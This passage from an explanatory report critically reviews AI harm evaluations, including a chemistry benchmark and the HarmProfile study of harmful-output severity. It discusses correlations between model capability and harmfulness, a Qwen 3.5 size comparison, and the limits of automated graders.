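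A high score doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. The human experts in the 2025 report scored 43.3% on the chemistry questions, below every model tested, but this doesn't prove that every model is a better chemist than they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or can carry out a task with several steps.

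### How harmful the answers are

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures severity more directly by collecting and grading more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 leading models, all of them tuned. Half of its harmfulness score comes from an automated grader that rates how harmful a text is from 0 to 1, and half comes from GPT-4o mini, which compares texts from different models and picks the more harmful one. Because the score applies only to harmful texts, it measures severity separately from how often a model refuses.

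Ma and colleagues conclude that harmfulness grows with capability, but their evidence is weak. They found a correlation of 0.35 between a model's harmfulness and its rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would appear about one time in seven (p = 0.149). These figures imply that about 18 models had a rating, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from about −0.14 to 0.70.

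The evidence on variety is stronger. More capable models wrote harmful texts about a wider range of topics and in more varied language (correlation 0.55, p = 0.018). Variety might increase expected harm by making a model useful to more kinds of wrongdoers, but it doesn't make any single answer more harmful.

The study also compares five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

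| Qwen 3.5 chat model | Parameters used per token | Harmfulness | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Harmfulness is clearly higher in the three larger models than in the two smaller ones, but it doesn't rise steadily within either group. Ma and colleagues suggest that harmfulness depends on the number of parameters a model uses per token. The 35-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, because it uses fewer parameters per token than the 4-billion-parameter model, yet its texts scored much higher. Total parameter count fits the results for these five models better, although one model family is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

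The graders' judgments are a limited guide to real danger. The two parts of the harmfulness score correlate only moderately (0.41), and a language model may give fluent, detailed text a higher score whether or not the details are correct. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which many apparently harmful answers turned out to be invented. If larger models mainly write more convincing but false answers, their scores would rise without any increase in the harm a user could do. Experts would have to check the answers to rule this out.

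Harmful outputs from the Qwen 3.5 family still seem to become more severe as model size increases, without becoming more frequent. Deniz and colleagues found that chat models of every size in this family almost always respond safely to new harmful requests. Among the harmful texts that Ma and colleagues obtained from the same family, those from the largest model scored 0.63 for harmfulness and those from the smallest scored 0.45. The score has no natural unit, so we can't use it to calculate how much the expected harm grew.
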